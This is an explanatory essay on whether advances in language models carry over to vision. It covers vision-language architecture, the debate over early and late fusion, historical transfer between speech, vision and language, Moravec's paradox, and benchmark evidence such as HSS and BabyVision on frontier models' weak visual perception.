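# Whether a breakthrough in language ability carries over to vision and other modalities

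## What would it mean for vision to follow language?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Further training turns it into an assistant or a programmer. These models have become much better at reasoning, mathematics and programming. Many also accept images, and some handle sound, video or robot movements. Researchers call each kind of input or output a modality, and they call a model that handles more than one a multimodal model.

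If a breakthrough in language carries over to other modalities, someone who sees models master mathematics can expect reliable readers of medical scans and capable robots soon afterwards. Otherwise, those forecasts need separate evidence. The gains so far look uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. But in an example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), it wrongly answered three times out of three that two more books would not fit into the visible gaps on a shelf.

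### From image to answer

Most models that accept images connect a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model in sequence. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a range of small models for comparison, using pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The software cuts a picture of that size into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. At this point each patch is only a list of colour values.

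The patches go into the vision encoder, which is usually a Vision Transformer. This is the same type of network that underlies language models, but it takes patches instead of words. Each layer mixes information between patches, and the encoder then outputs one vector (a long list of numbers) for each patch. By then, the vector for a patch on a dog's ear probably carries some information about the dog.

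A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector of a fixed length. The connecting network, or projection, converts the encoder's output to that length. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, it also groups the patch vectors to save computation (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on the successor model, describes merging each two-by-two block into one visual token, so 256 patches become 64 tokens, about as many as in a couple of sentences.

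The visual tokens then enter the language model, called the language backbone, in the same sequence as the user's question. In each layer, the words of the question can draw on the visual tokens through attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer passes information between positions. The backbone then produces its answer one token at a time, as it would for any text.

People expect language ability to carry over to vision because the language model is by far the largest part of a vision-language model, so improving it should improve the whole. In the largest Qwen3-VL, the language model has 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 22 billion are active for any one token. The vision encoder has about 400 million. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introductory book, describes the language model as the main "reasoning engine" of the system.

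The training signal is some reason for caution. In training, Brown and colleagues score their models only on the text they predict, not on image tokens. The models therefore learn from a visual detail only to the extent that it helps them predict words, and a caption like "a dog on a beach" teaches them very little about where the dog stands.

### Joining the parts late or early

Developers usually train the language model and the vision encoder separately and connect them afterwards, which researchers call late fusion. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba first trained only the network connecting the two, on about 67 billion tokens. It then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed text and image data, another trillion with longer inputs and more video, and a final 100 billion with very long documents and videos. Simpler systems keep the encoder and the language model frozen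 throughout. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) says this simpler approach leads to "capped cross-modal capacity", because the encoder cannot adapt to what the language model needs.

The alternative is early fusion, or native multimodal training, in which a model trains on text and images together from the beginning. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) counts Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini among the models of this kind, and argues that late fusion holds vision back by forcing visual signals into a space already shaped by language. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) instead found that, at any given model size, late fusion favoured vision while early fusion preserved text performance. Late fusion's visual advantage shrank with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large would keep half of it. The two papers therefore disagree about which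 approach is better for vision, at least for small models.

Training on images early and leaving out the vision encoder are separate choices, though they often go together. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) drops the encoder and feeds image patches to the backbone through a single projection layer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 keeps an encoder but trains it from scratch along with the backbone. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling as an "encoder-free" model, but its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has a 292-million-parameter encoder.

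Brown and colleagues tested what the encoder contributes by training every variant from scratch on the same data with the same total computation. With a backbone of 1.7 billion parameters, a model with an encoder averaged 44.4% on 16 visual question-answering benchmarks, while a model without one averaged 39.0%. They then enlarged the encoder-free model's backbone by the 0.4 billion parameters it lacked, which both text and images could use. Its text scores rose slightly, but its visual average stayed below 39%. When they instead added parameters reserved for image tokens to the first eight layers of the backbone, the visual average reached 45.0%. Shared parameters therefore did not substitute for parameters dedicated to images, even within one network. The largest backbone they tried had 6.4 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, and the experiment varied the backbone's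 size rather than its reasoning ability.

### Perception and reasoning

Perception means correctly identifying the objects, positions, sizes, counts and lines in an image. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from information already obtained. *From Structure to Synergy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of perception, makes a similar distinction. It includes tasks whose core difficulty is extracting visual evidence and leaves out mathematical problem solving.

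A small geometry problem can require both reading a drawing and reasoning about it. Suppose a diagram shows a triangle BDF with 65° written inside the corner at F and a small square at D, the usual sign for a right angle, and the question asks for the angle at B. The solver has to see from the drawing that the 65° belongs to F and that D is a right angle. The solver can then find B without the drawing, because the angles of a triangle add up to 180° and 180° − 90° − 65° = 25°.

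In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 926 geometry problems around this split. They test models on each problem in three ways. They ask short questions about single facts in the diagram, such as which angle measures 65°. They replace the diagram with a complete written description, so that only the deduction remains. They also give the original problem with its diagram. Some models answer every question about the diagram and solve the written version, but still get the original wrong. Chung and colleagues count these cases separately, as failures to combine the two skills, though they acknowledge that some may come from a lower-level difficulty, such as finding the right part of the figure.

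Perception can fail even when a model recognises every symbol on the page. Kang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CVIF*, describe a diagram in which three lines meet at a point B, with 43° written between two of them. The model reads the number and the letter correctly but assigns the 43° to angle ABC, the conventional choice, because it makes too little use of line BD, which shows which angle is meant. Better reasoning would not help, because even a proof with no further mistakes would reach a wrong answer if it started from the misplaced 43°.

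This makes "vision has improved" ambiguous. A model's score on diagrams can rise because it perceives more or because it makes better use of what it already perceived, and a language breakthrough might well improve only the latter.

### Four routes from language to vision

Vision could follow language most directly through transfer inside one model, where training the backbone on text also improves its performance on images. A clean test would keep the vision encoder and the image data fixed, train the backbone further on text only, and then measure perception and reasoning separately. It would also need to repeat the visual test without the images, as a blind control, because a stronger language model is better at guessing answers from the wording of the questions.

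A laboratory can also apply a method developed for text models to vision without reusing a text model itself. *Perception, Reason, Think, and Plan* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 540 publications, traces two cases. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, began with text models, and researchers then adapted it to images. Reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and reinforces the successful ones, spread to multimodal models in the same way after the text model DeepSeek-R1 appeared. Adapting a method this way requires image data and, for reinforcement learning, some way to check the answers. Good evidence of such transfer would be dated examples of methods that worked first in text and later in vision, with comparisons that separate the effect of the method from the effect of more data. Failed adaptations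 should be counted too, but they are harder to find because people seldom publish them.

Shared investment could make language and vision improve together without any technical link between them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, and the same chips can train on text or images. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's records in mathematics, programming and the operation of computer screens in one release. An outsider cannot tell from that announcement which gains came from a common ability and which from separate teams with separate budgets. Companies that invested heavily in language but neglected vision would help distinguish these explanations. If their models' vision stalled, then investment explains most of the joint improvement elsewhere. Language could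 still be an indirect cause, since its successes attract the investment.

Language models could also do vision research themselves. This would not require language and vision to overlap inside a network, because a model that has never processed an image could still write the training code for one that does. A modest version already exists. To build the training data for Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's team used an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to rewrite the captions of images from the web, and used Qwen2.5-VL with specialised text-recognition models to label 30 million images without human annotators. But these models could already process images, so this is weak evidence of what language ability alone would contribute. Stronger evidence would be a finding that teams whose models choose and run experiments make faster progress in vision than similar teams without such models.

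### "The same wave" as a lag

One way to test whether vision advances "in the same wave" as language is to measure the lag between language reaching some level of ability and vision reaching a comparable one. The research group Epoch AI has measured this kind of lag between open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, and closed ones. It scored models on a single scale of general capability and found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points, or about four months.

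Language and vision have no such common scale, since 80% on a mathematics test and 80% on a counting test have nothing to do with each other. One substitute is human time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in time taken by human professionals, that the model completes half the time. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), software and reasoning tasks had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons for using a computer through its screen and web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter and doubled at a similar rate. When two horizons double every $T$ months, the lag is

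$$L = T \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{h_{\text{language}}}{h_{\text{vision}}}\right).$$

A ratio of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. This agrees with METR's summary, which puts the lag at about two years.

The formula only works while both rates are equal. If vision doubles more slowly than language, the lag grows every month, so a single figure for it is misleading. METR found such a case in self-driving, where performance took about 20 months to double.

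The example also shows that a lag can easily measure something other than vision. One of the two computer-use benchmarks, WebArena, supplies web pages as structured text, and horizons on it were about as short as on OSWorld, which supplies screenshots, so poor vision can hardly explain the short horizons. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the OSWorld failures that its makers examined, and these might be a fault of perception or of the tools. The method doesn't work for video, because longer videos were barely harder than short ones. The figures also describe the models of March 2025, so the two-year lag is out of date.

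A fair test would therefore fix the comparable levels before anyone looks at the scores, measure the lag at more than one of them, and check whether it shrinks from one generation of models to the next. Most people would count a stable lag of a few months as the same wave. They would not count a lag of two years when horizons double every four months, because the leading domain's horizon would grow by a factor of 64 in that time.

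### Must follow, tends to follow, or follows if paid for

People who say that vision will follow language may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that a large enough gain in language always produces a gain in vision, whatever the developers do. Of the four routes, only transfer inside one model could support this claim. One clear counterexample would refute it, such as a model whose reasoning improved greatly through training on text while its perception did not improve.

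People may also mean that advances in vision have usually followed advances in language. A few exceptions would not refute this. Scores that rise together across many models and years would support it, whatever caused the rise. It justifies a forecast only while the conditions behind the past pattern hold, including companies' willingness to spend on vision.

The remaining claim is that vision follows only if developers separately devote image data, computation and researchers' time to it. Alibaba's team did so for Qwen3-VL, whose four training stages total about 2.2 trillion tokens, including text, on top of the original language model's training. Only a comparison with a training recipe that used fewer resources could show how far vision would have come without that investment.

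The last two claims can both be true. If every large company pays for work on vision each time its language models improve, vision will follow language year after year but still depend on that spending. It would then be correct to say that vision does not follow automatically, but anyone who took this to mean that vision does not follow at all would make bad forecasts. The difference would show up if a company stopped paying for the work or if the right kind of images ran short. Research by language models could make the difference harder to see by making the work on vision cheap.

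## Did earlier breakthroughs spread from one modality to another?

We can partly test the claim that vision tends to follow language against the history of deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. Deep learning changed speech recognition first, then image recognition, and language only some years later. Methods have repeatedly spread between these fields, though engineers then had to train models on the new kind of data, and trained models and abilities have spread much less.

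### Speech, then images, then language

Before 2009, speech recognisers mostly relied on Gaussian mixture models, a statistical method for judging which speech sound a short stretch of audio contains. That year researchers presented a network with up to eight hidden layers, trained on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences, using a procedure from 2006. According to *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013), it was only slightly better than the best existing system. But the two made very different errors, which encouraged further work.

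By 2012 deep networks were clearly ahead of older speech recognition systems. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) summarised results on five larger tasks. On Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations, a deep network cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. The network was trained on 309 hours of speech and matched a combination of older systems trained on about 2,000 hours. On broadcast news the error rate fell much less, from 18.8% to 17.5%.

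The comparable breakthrough in image recognition also came in 2012, when the network now known as AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2017 reprint of their 2012 paper).

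The vision breakthrough came three years after the one in speech, but common causes explain this timing at least as well as influence from speech does. Both fields used backpropagation, a training algorithm already widely used in the 1980s. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that deep networks had lacked only labelled data and computing power. AlexNet used 1.2 million labelled photographs and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. The fields also shared a researcher, Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote all three of these papers.

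Convolution is a clearer case of spread, from vision to speech, but it helped only after speech researchers had adapted it. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it can detect an edge wherever the edge appears. Speech researchers had tried the idea and abandoned it. Deng and colleagues write that this was probably because those researchers moved the filters along the time axis. Other parts of a speech recogniser already coped with variation in timing. In 2012 Abdel-Hamid and colleagues moved the filters across frequencies instead, which helps with differences between speakers' vocal tracts, and accuracy on TIMIT improved.

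Language was behind at this stage. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, reprints a 2016 magazine table of what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, programming and mathematics. The later breakthrough in language drew on work in vision. The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017 for translation, uses residual connections, shortcuts around its layers that He and colleagues had developed for image recognition.

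The transformer then spread from language to vision. It soon became the standard network for text and the basis of large language models such as GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, October 2020) described its use in vision as still limited. Researchers had mostly added attention to convolutional networks or used it to replace some of their components. Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead fed image patches straight into a plain transformer, taking the design from language models but learning the weights from images. After pretraining on a large collection of images, this Vision Transformer rivalled the best convolutional networks and needed substantially less computation to train.

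CLIP, which OpenAI released a few months later, in early 2021, used language in training. It has one network for images and another for text, and OpenAI trained both on captioned pictures until a picture and its caption produced similar vectors. A user can then sort pictures into new categories by typing the category names, without any labelled examples. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) highlights this result. Among early results, it comes closest to an ability passing from language to vision. However, CLIP required a great many captioned pictures, and it did not draw on any existing language model's reasoning ability.

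| What spread | Worked first in | Then in | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks (method) | Speech, 2009 | Images, 2012 | 3 years, perhaps from common causes |
| Convolution (method) | Images, by the 1990s | Speech, 2012 | Over 10 years, with one abandoned attempt |
| Residual connections (method) | Images, 2015 | Translation, 2017 | Under 2 years |
| Transformer (method) | Translation, 2017 | Images, 2020 | Over 3 years |
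| GPT-2's weights (trained model) | Text, 2019 | Images, 2021 | 2 years, with a disputed gain |

Most of these lags are too long to count as the same wave. They also come only from methods that eventually worked, so they can't show how often a method fails to carry over. Training by predicting what comes next in raw data, which is part of how language models are made, has not worked as well with video. Lags are probably shorter now than they were in 2017, though. Text and image models both use transformers, so a new training method for one can be applied to the other without first developing a new kind of network.

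### Reusing a text-trained model on images

The last row of the table describes the closest early test of transfer inside one model. Lu and colleagues froze GPT-2's attention and feedforward layers. They trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the vectors that mark position and some scaling factors, which together make up about 0.09% of the model. Image patches could therefore exchange information only through connections that GPT-2 had learned from text.

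They tested this on seven classification tasks. Two used strings of bits, one used nested list operations such as finding the maximum of several numbers, and one involved predicting a protein's fold. The other three used images: handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a harder version of CIFAR-10 that presents each image in greyscale, one pixel at a time.

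The frozen model roughly matched transformers fully trained on each task. On CIFAR-10 it scored 72.1%, compared with 70.3% for the fully trained transformer, but the frozen model had 36 layers and the fully trained one had 3. With the usual 12 layers, the frozen model scored 68.2%. The same network with frozen random weights scored 61.7%, and a similar frozen network trained on images scored 72.5%. Training on text therefore helped GPT-2 classify images, though less than training on images would have, and the network with random weights already achieved most of the accuracy.

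Lu and colleagues concluded that the model's computation was to some degree independent of modality. They also found that larger versions of GPT-2 did better on CIFAR-10, an image classification test. This doesn't show that stronger language models are better at vision, because larger networks with random weights also did better. The advantage of text training over random weights was 6.5 points at 12 layers, 5.8 at 24 and 6.4 at 36, so it did not grow with the model.

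About four months later, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) refuted the claim that freezing does not reduce accuracy. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, they repeated four of the tasks with many learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. Lu's team had used a single learning rate for nearly everything, and it happened to be just below the point at which fully trained models break down. With the best rate for each model, the accuracies (in per cent) were:

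| 12-layer GPT-2 | List operations | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, text-trained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained from text-trained weights | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Freezing the model is clearly worse than training all of it on the new task. That leaves the last two rows as the evidence for transfer, and the gain there is uneven. Pretraining on text helped a lot when the model received the image pixel by pixel, helped very slightly with digits, and made no difference on ordinary CIFAR-10. Rothermel and colleagues leave open which features of a task determine how much it helps.

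Later work mostly supports a modest benefit. *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (2023) reports that adding a frozen transformer block from a language model to an image network, between two small trainable layers, improved results even on tasks without any text. In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) started a Vision Transformer from the weights of BERT, an older text model, and it did better on ImageNet than one trained from scratch. In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, Luo and Shen (2026) trained whole models on ImageNet, both from text-trained weights and from scratch. GPT-2 reached 68.8% from text-trained weights and 66.5% from scratch. For Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a newer and larger model, the figures were 67.7% and 64.0%.

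Llama's advantage was far bigger on CIFAR-100, a small dataset with 100 classes, where it scored 64.7% against 49.3% from scratch. That gap should not all be credited to language, since Llama from scratch did worse there than the much smaller GPT-2 from scratch (58.0%).

 Part of the gain probably comes from avoiding a bad start on too little data.

Luo and Shen also gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. GPT-2 fitted 93.9% of the training labels when it started from text-trained weights and 34.2% when trained from scratch. Knowing what dogs or lorries look like doesn't help with random labels, so text training seems at least partly to make a network easier to train on anything. That is useful, but it falls far short of visual ability. All these experiments used small models and mostly tested classification, and none checked whether starting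 from a language model that reasons better helps more with vision.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is an older reason to doubt that progress in reasoning brings progress in perception. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance from computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

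His explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the parts of animal brains that handle seeing and moving. These skills work unconsciously, so they feel easy. Abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". On this view, reasoning feels hard because human brains are still bad at it, and a machine may need much less to match people at reasoning than at seeing or moving.

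Erdil (2024) rebuilt this argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* and used it to predict which work AI would automate first. Erdil compares the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, with the brain's 100 trillion connections, which would fill about 100 terabytes at one byte each. Evolution could therefore have encoded only the brain's general layout and way of learning, not each individual connection, and each person has to learn the rest.

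Erdil then compares brains with AI systems on computation, data and algorithms. He estimates that a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations by the age of 30. Leading AI systems had already used at least that much computation in training, and far more data than a person ever receives, so where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. He expects to find those algorithms in skills that are both old and important for survival and reproduction, because natural selection acted on those skills strongly and for a long time. He adds the second condition as a correction to Moravec, since basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

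Erdil therefore argues that AI should automate a task earlier if evolution did little to optimise it and if AI can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. He suggests roughly judging the first condition by how far the best people outperform average people after equal training. Mathematicians differ enormously in productivity, whereas nearly everyone can walk and recognise a cup. His candidates for early automation include the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and writing or composing. He expected the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be automated later. He calls this view speculative and treats it as one piece of evidence among several.

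The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects this approach in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He writes that nobody has tested the paradox by plotting how hard a sample of tasks is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to show a negative correlation. In his view, the paradox describes what the AI community finds worth working on and cannot predict what will be easy.

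Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed settings with complete rules, such as stacking blocks. Reasoning about the open world needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. He suspects that a machine may not be able to learn abstract reasoning separately from the older abilities beneath it. Vision, once a standard example of the paradox, had its breakthrough around 2012, from ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book.

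### How the two arguments fare against the record

The selection effect is a strong objection to the popular version of the paradox, because it would produce the pattern even if difficulty for people and difficulty for machines were unrelated. It is a weaker objection to Erdil's version, which concerns the order in which AI masters tasks that researchers do care about. Many people wanted both household robots and programs that write software, so a lack of interest cannot fully explain why the programs came first.

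The 2012 breakthrough in object recognition is a bigger problem for Erdil. Recognising objects is an ancient and vital skill, yet the breakthrough came years before machines could write an essay or a working program. An advantage in data does not explain this either. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs, and a person who takes in one new view per second would see that many in about three weeks of waking life. A defender of the paradox could answer that choosing one of 1,000 labels is a small part of seeing, and GPT-6 Astra's trouble with gaps on a bookshelf fits that answer. But then the paradox applies to particular visual skills and supports few conclusions about vision as a whole.

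Erdil's forecast for mathematics and programming has held up well. It was not very bold, because models that reason at length before answering were already improving quickly at mathematics in late 2024. Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved". In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra's results have since made that judgement out of date. Narayanan's suggestion that reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning ways to check an answer quickly and reliably, has held up better. Mathematics and programming have unusually good verifiers.

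Self-driving cars are evidence against any simple rule that advances in perception must come after advances in language. Narayanan points out that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, long before chatbots were useful, and that its cars are now in service. This took a long and expensive effort aimed at driving, which fits the claim that progress outside language follows if someone funds it.

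Neither argument gives a reason to expect a language breakthrough alone to improve vision, but they differ on what would limit progress in vision. If Erdil is right, perception should stay difficult even where data is plentiful and answers are easy to check, because the brain's algorithms for it are so good. If verifiers matter more, visual tasks whose answers a program can check, such as counting objects in computer-generated scenes, should improve quickly once laboratories train on them.

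## How well do the strongest language models see?

GPT-6 Astra solves 97.6% of the mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI, but it scored only 53.6% on a visual test that ordinary adults find easy. People scored 93.1% on the test, which comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (HSS) by Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026). Scale AI's Scale Labs leaderboard has since put Google's Gemini 4 Argon slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 55.4%, but the margins of error are about four points either way.

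Other models are similarly uneven. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the mathematics test and 40.8% on HSS, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and 30.0%. The two tests use different scales, so it is more useful to compare the models with people. The models are bad at judging scenes that nearly everyone can judge, even though they do very well at mathematics that few people can do at all.

### How HSS works

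Scale AI built HSS with Elorian, a company that develops visual models. HSS has 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about video clips of up to 28 minutes. Guo and colleagues wanted to test what people infer from a scene at a glance that the picture does not show directly. Some questions are about time, such as what a fish will hit if it keeps swimming in the same direction. Others are about space (what would fit into a gap, what somebody could reach or see), people's intentions and social roles, or patterns and consequences.

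Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of review cut these to 1,164, then 559, then 522. Reviewers rejected a question if an enlarged crop of the picture would make the answer obvious, if it required calculation or specialist knowledge, or if they disagreed on the answer.

Models answer in their own words. Each question comes with a human-written reference answer and a list of facts that a correct answer must contain, usually just one. Claude Opus 5 checks the model's answer against the list without seeing the picture. Most models had three attempts at every question, and the score is the average share of correct attempts. When Guo and colleagues regraded five models' answers with graders from OpenAI and Google, the ranking stayed the same and no model's score varied by more than 3.6 points between graders.

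Twenty people took the test under the same conditions. They felt unsure about only 63 of the questions and still got 85.7% of those right. Their overall score of 93.1% is high partly because reviewers kept only questions on which people agreed, so it doesn't measure how well people judge scenes in general.

Guo and colleagues also ran a blind control, in which GPT-6 Astra answered without the images and videos and scored 6.6%. It got 67 questions right at least once, mostly ones with two possible answers, but only four on all three attempts. For example, when asked whether a rowing boat had passed in front of another boat or behind it, the model correctly said "behind" the first time and then changed its answer. The instructions for this rerun told the model not to guess, so guessing might score a little higher than 6.6%. But most HSS questions are open-ended, and guessing is very unlikely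 to account for much of the 53.6%.

### What the models get wrong

One photograph shows horses pulling a plough, and the models were asked whether the chains between the harness and the plough are bearing its weight. GPT-6 Astra answered no, saying that the chains hung in slack curves, but they are straight and taut. Slack chains would carry no load, so the model reasoned correctly from a false observation. Elorian reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake, and that all three models repeated it on every attempt.

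Another question is whether a diver can see a certain black fish. To answer it, a model only has to work out which way the diver is facing and where the fish is relative to the diver. GPT-6 Astra replied that the fish was in front of the diver with nothing in between, but the diver is swimming to the right and the fish is behind the diver, to the left.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong first attempts by 24 models by main cause. They attributed 53% to perception, meaning that the model misread something visible, such as who a person was, which way an object faced or how large a gap was. In another 41%, the model failed to infer something the scene only implied, such as an intention or an earlier event. Only 5% were failures of reasoning, in which the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion. The models also often shared a cause of failure. When at least five models got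 a question wrong, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

This is good evidence that perception is a serious weakness, but the 5% is weaker evidence that reasoning is not one. The reviewers had already removed every question that needed calculation or expert knowledge, so the remaining questions required little difficult reasoning. The two larger groups are also hard to separate. About half of the second group, or 21% of all failures, are cases where the model missed the decisive clue, which many people would call a failure to see. Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes by reading the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but it did not have the picture and so could not check what was visible.

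A few of the reference answers are open to dispute. GPT-6 Astra answered no to the bookshelf question on the grounds that the last book almost touched a separator. The reference answer is that two more books would fit, but only if someone first pushed the other books along and stood them up straighter. On a question about what had caused a heap of debris, GPT-6 Astra lost the point for suggesting an earthquake, because the reference answer is that nobody can tell from the picture. Such questions can explain only a small part of the gap, though, because people were graded against the same reference answers and still scored 93.1%.

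### Longer reasoning and tools

More reasoning before each answer helps somewhat, but less than one would expect if models already had the visual information and merely used it badly. Between their lowest and highest reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra gained about 11 points on HSS, Claude Opus 5.5 about 6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 3. These figures are averages of each model's gains in the four areas, weighted by the number of questions in each. On questions about what a person or object could reach, GPT-6 Astra scored 22% at both settings.

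Guo and colleagues also highlight a case in which more reasoning hurt performance. On questions about past events, GPT-6 Astra's score fell by 14 points between the third and fourth of its five reasoning settings. But that is a difference of seven questions out of 50, each attempted once, so it could easily be chance.

Tools made a bigger difference to some models. Guo and colleagues ran four models on 388 of the questions inside Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming agents. These agents let a model write and run code to crop a picture, enlarge part of it or extract extra frames from a video.

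| Model | Agent | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.8 | 51.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 41.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 28.4 | 35.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 54.4 | 59.3 |

The Claude models' larger gains came with many more steps, a median of 57 to 72 per question, compared with 14 to 18 for the OpenAI models. In one clip, taken at the end of a rugby match, Claude Opus 5 without tools picked the wrong winner on all three attempts. It mistook a kneeling player in white for one of the losers. With tools, it extracted up to eight frames per second from the moments after the whistle, enlarged a small group of players and found the white team celebrating, a detail that was small and brief in the original clip.

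Looking more closely at a picture does not help models judge depth. Across the four pairs of models and agents, tools reduced most kinds of perception error by about a fifth. The exception was a common error in which models assume that two things that overlap in a flat picture also line up in space. They made this error 102 times without tools and 101 times with them.

One such question is where a hanging light bulb would land relative to a bald man if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered on every attempt that the bulb would land behind him. With tools, it measured the pixel positions of the bulb and the head, drew a vertical line down the picture and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It noted that the bulb might be hanging behind him but dismissed the possibility.

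For video, the result also depends on how much of the clip the model receives. GPT-6 Astra receives at most 500 separate frames per clip, or about one every three seconds for the longest clip. When Guo and colleagues cut the limit to 10 frames, its score on the video questions fell from 51.7% to 33.8%. A limit of 100 frames was enough to restore most of the lost score, so raising the limit above 500 would probably not close much of the remaining gap.

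### BabyVision

HSS by design excludes questions that can be answered just by looking carefully. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) tests the more basic skills that such questions require. Its 388 questions fall into 22 types, including spotting the odd one out among near-identical patterns, following a line through a tangle, solving mazes, counting stacked blocks and predicting how folded paper will look. The team took example questions from textbooks and tests for children under 12, searched the internet for similar images, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer.

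Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Chen and colleagues also gave a 20-question version to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The age comparisons are rough, because all the children came from a single school population and the test had only 20 questions.

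One of the puzzles has three tangled lines running from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro switched lines at a crossing, so it matched the cup with the apple core's bin and the apple core with the cup's. Its scores varied widely by type of question. It got 83.3% on one kind of line-tracing, 13.2% on another, and 20.5% on counting blocks, where the adults made no mistakes.

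Chen and colleagues think models fail because they reduce what they see to words, which cannot capture the exact curve of a line or the outline of a shape. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* calls this the "verbalization bottleneck". The written reasoning that Chen and colleagues reproduce fits this explanation, since it describes at length shapes that a person would compare by eye. However, the language backbone receives the image as vectors, so the model does not have to turn it into words first. The vectors might instead lack the detail, or the model might never have learned to use it.

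A second experiment also suggests that reliance on words is not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions so that image generators could draw their answers, for instance by tracing the path through a maze. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the three generators solved a single maze or line-connecting puzzle. Answering without words was clearly not enough for them to solve most of the questions, though these are different models with weaknesses of their own.

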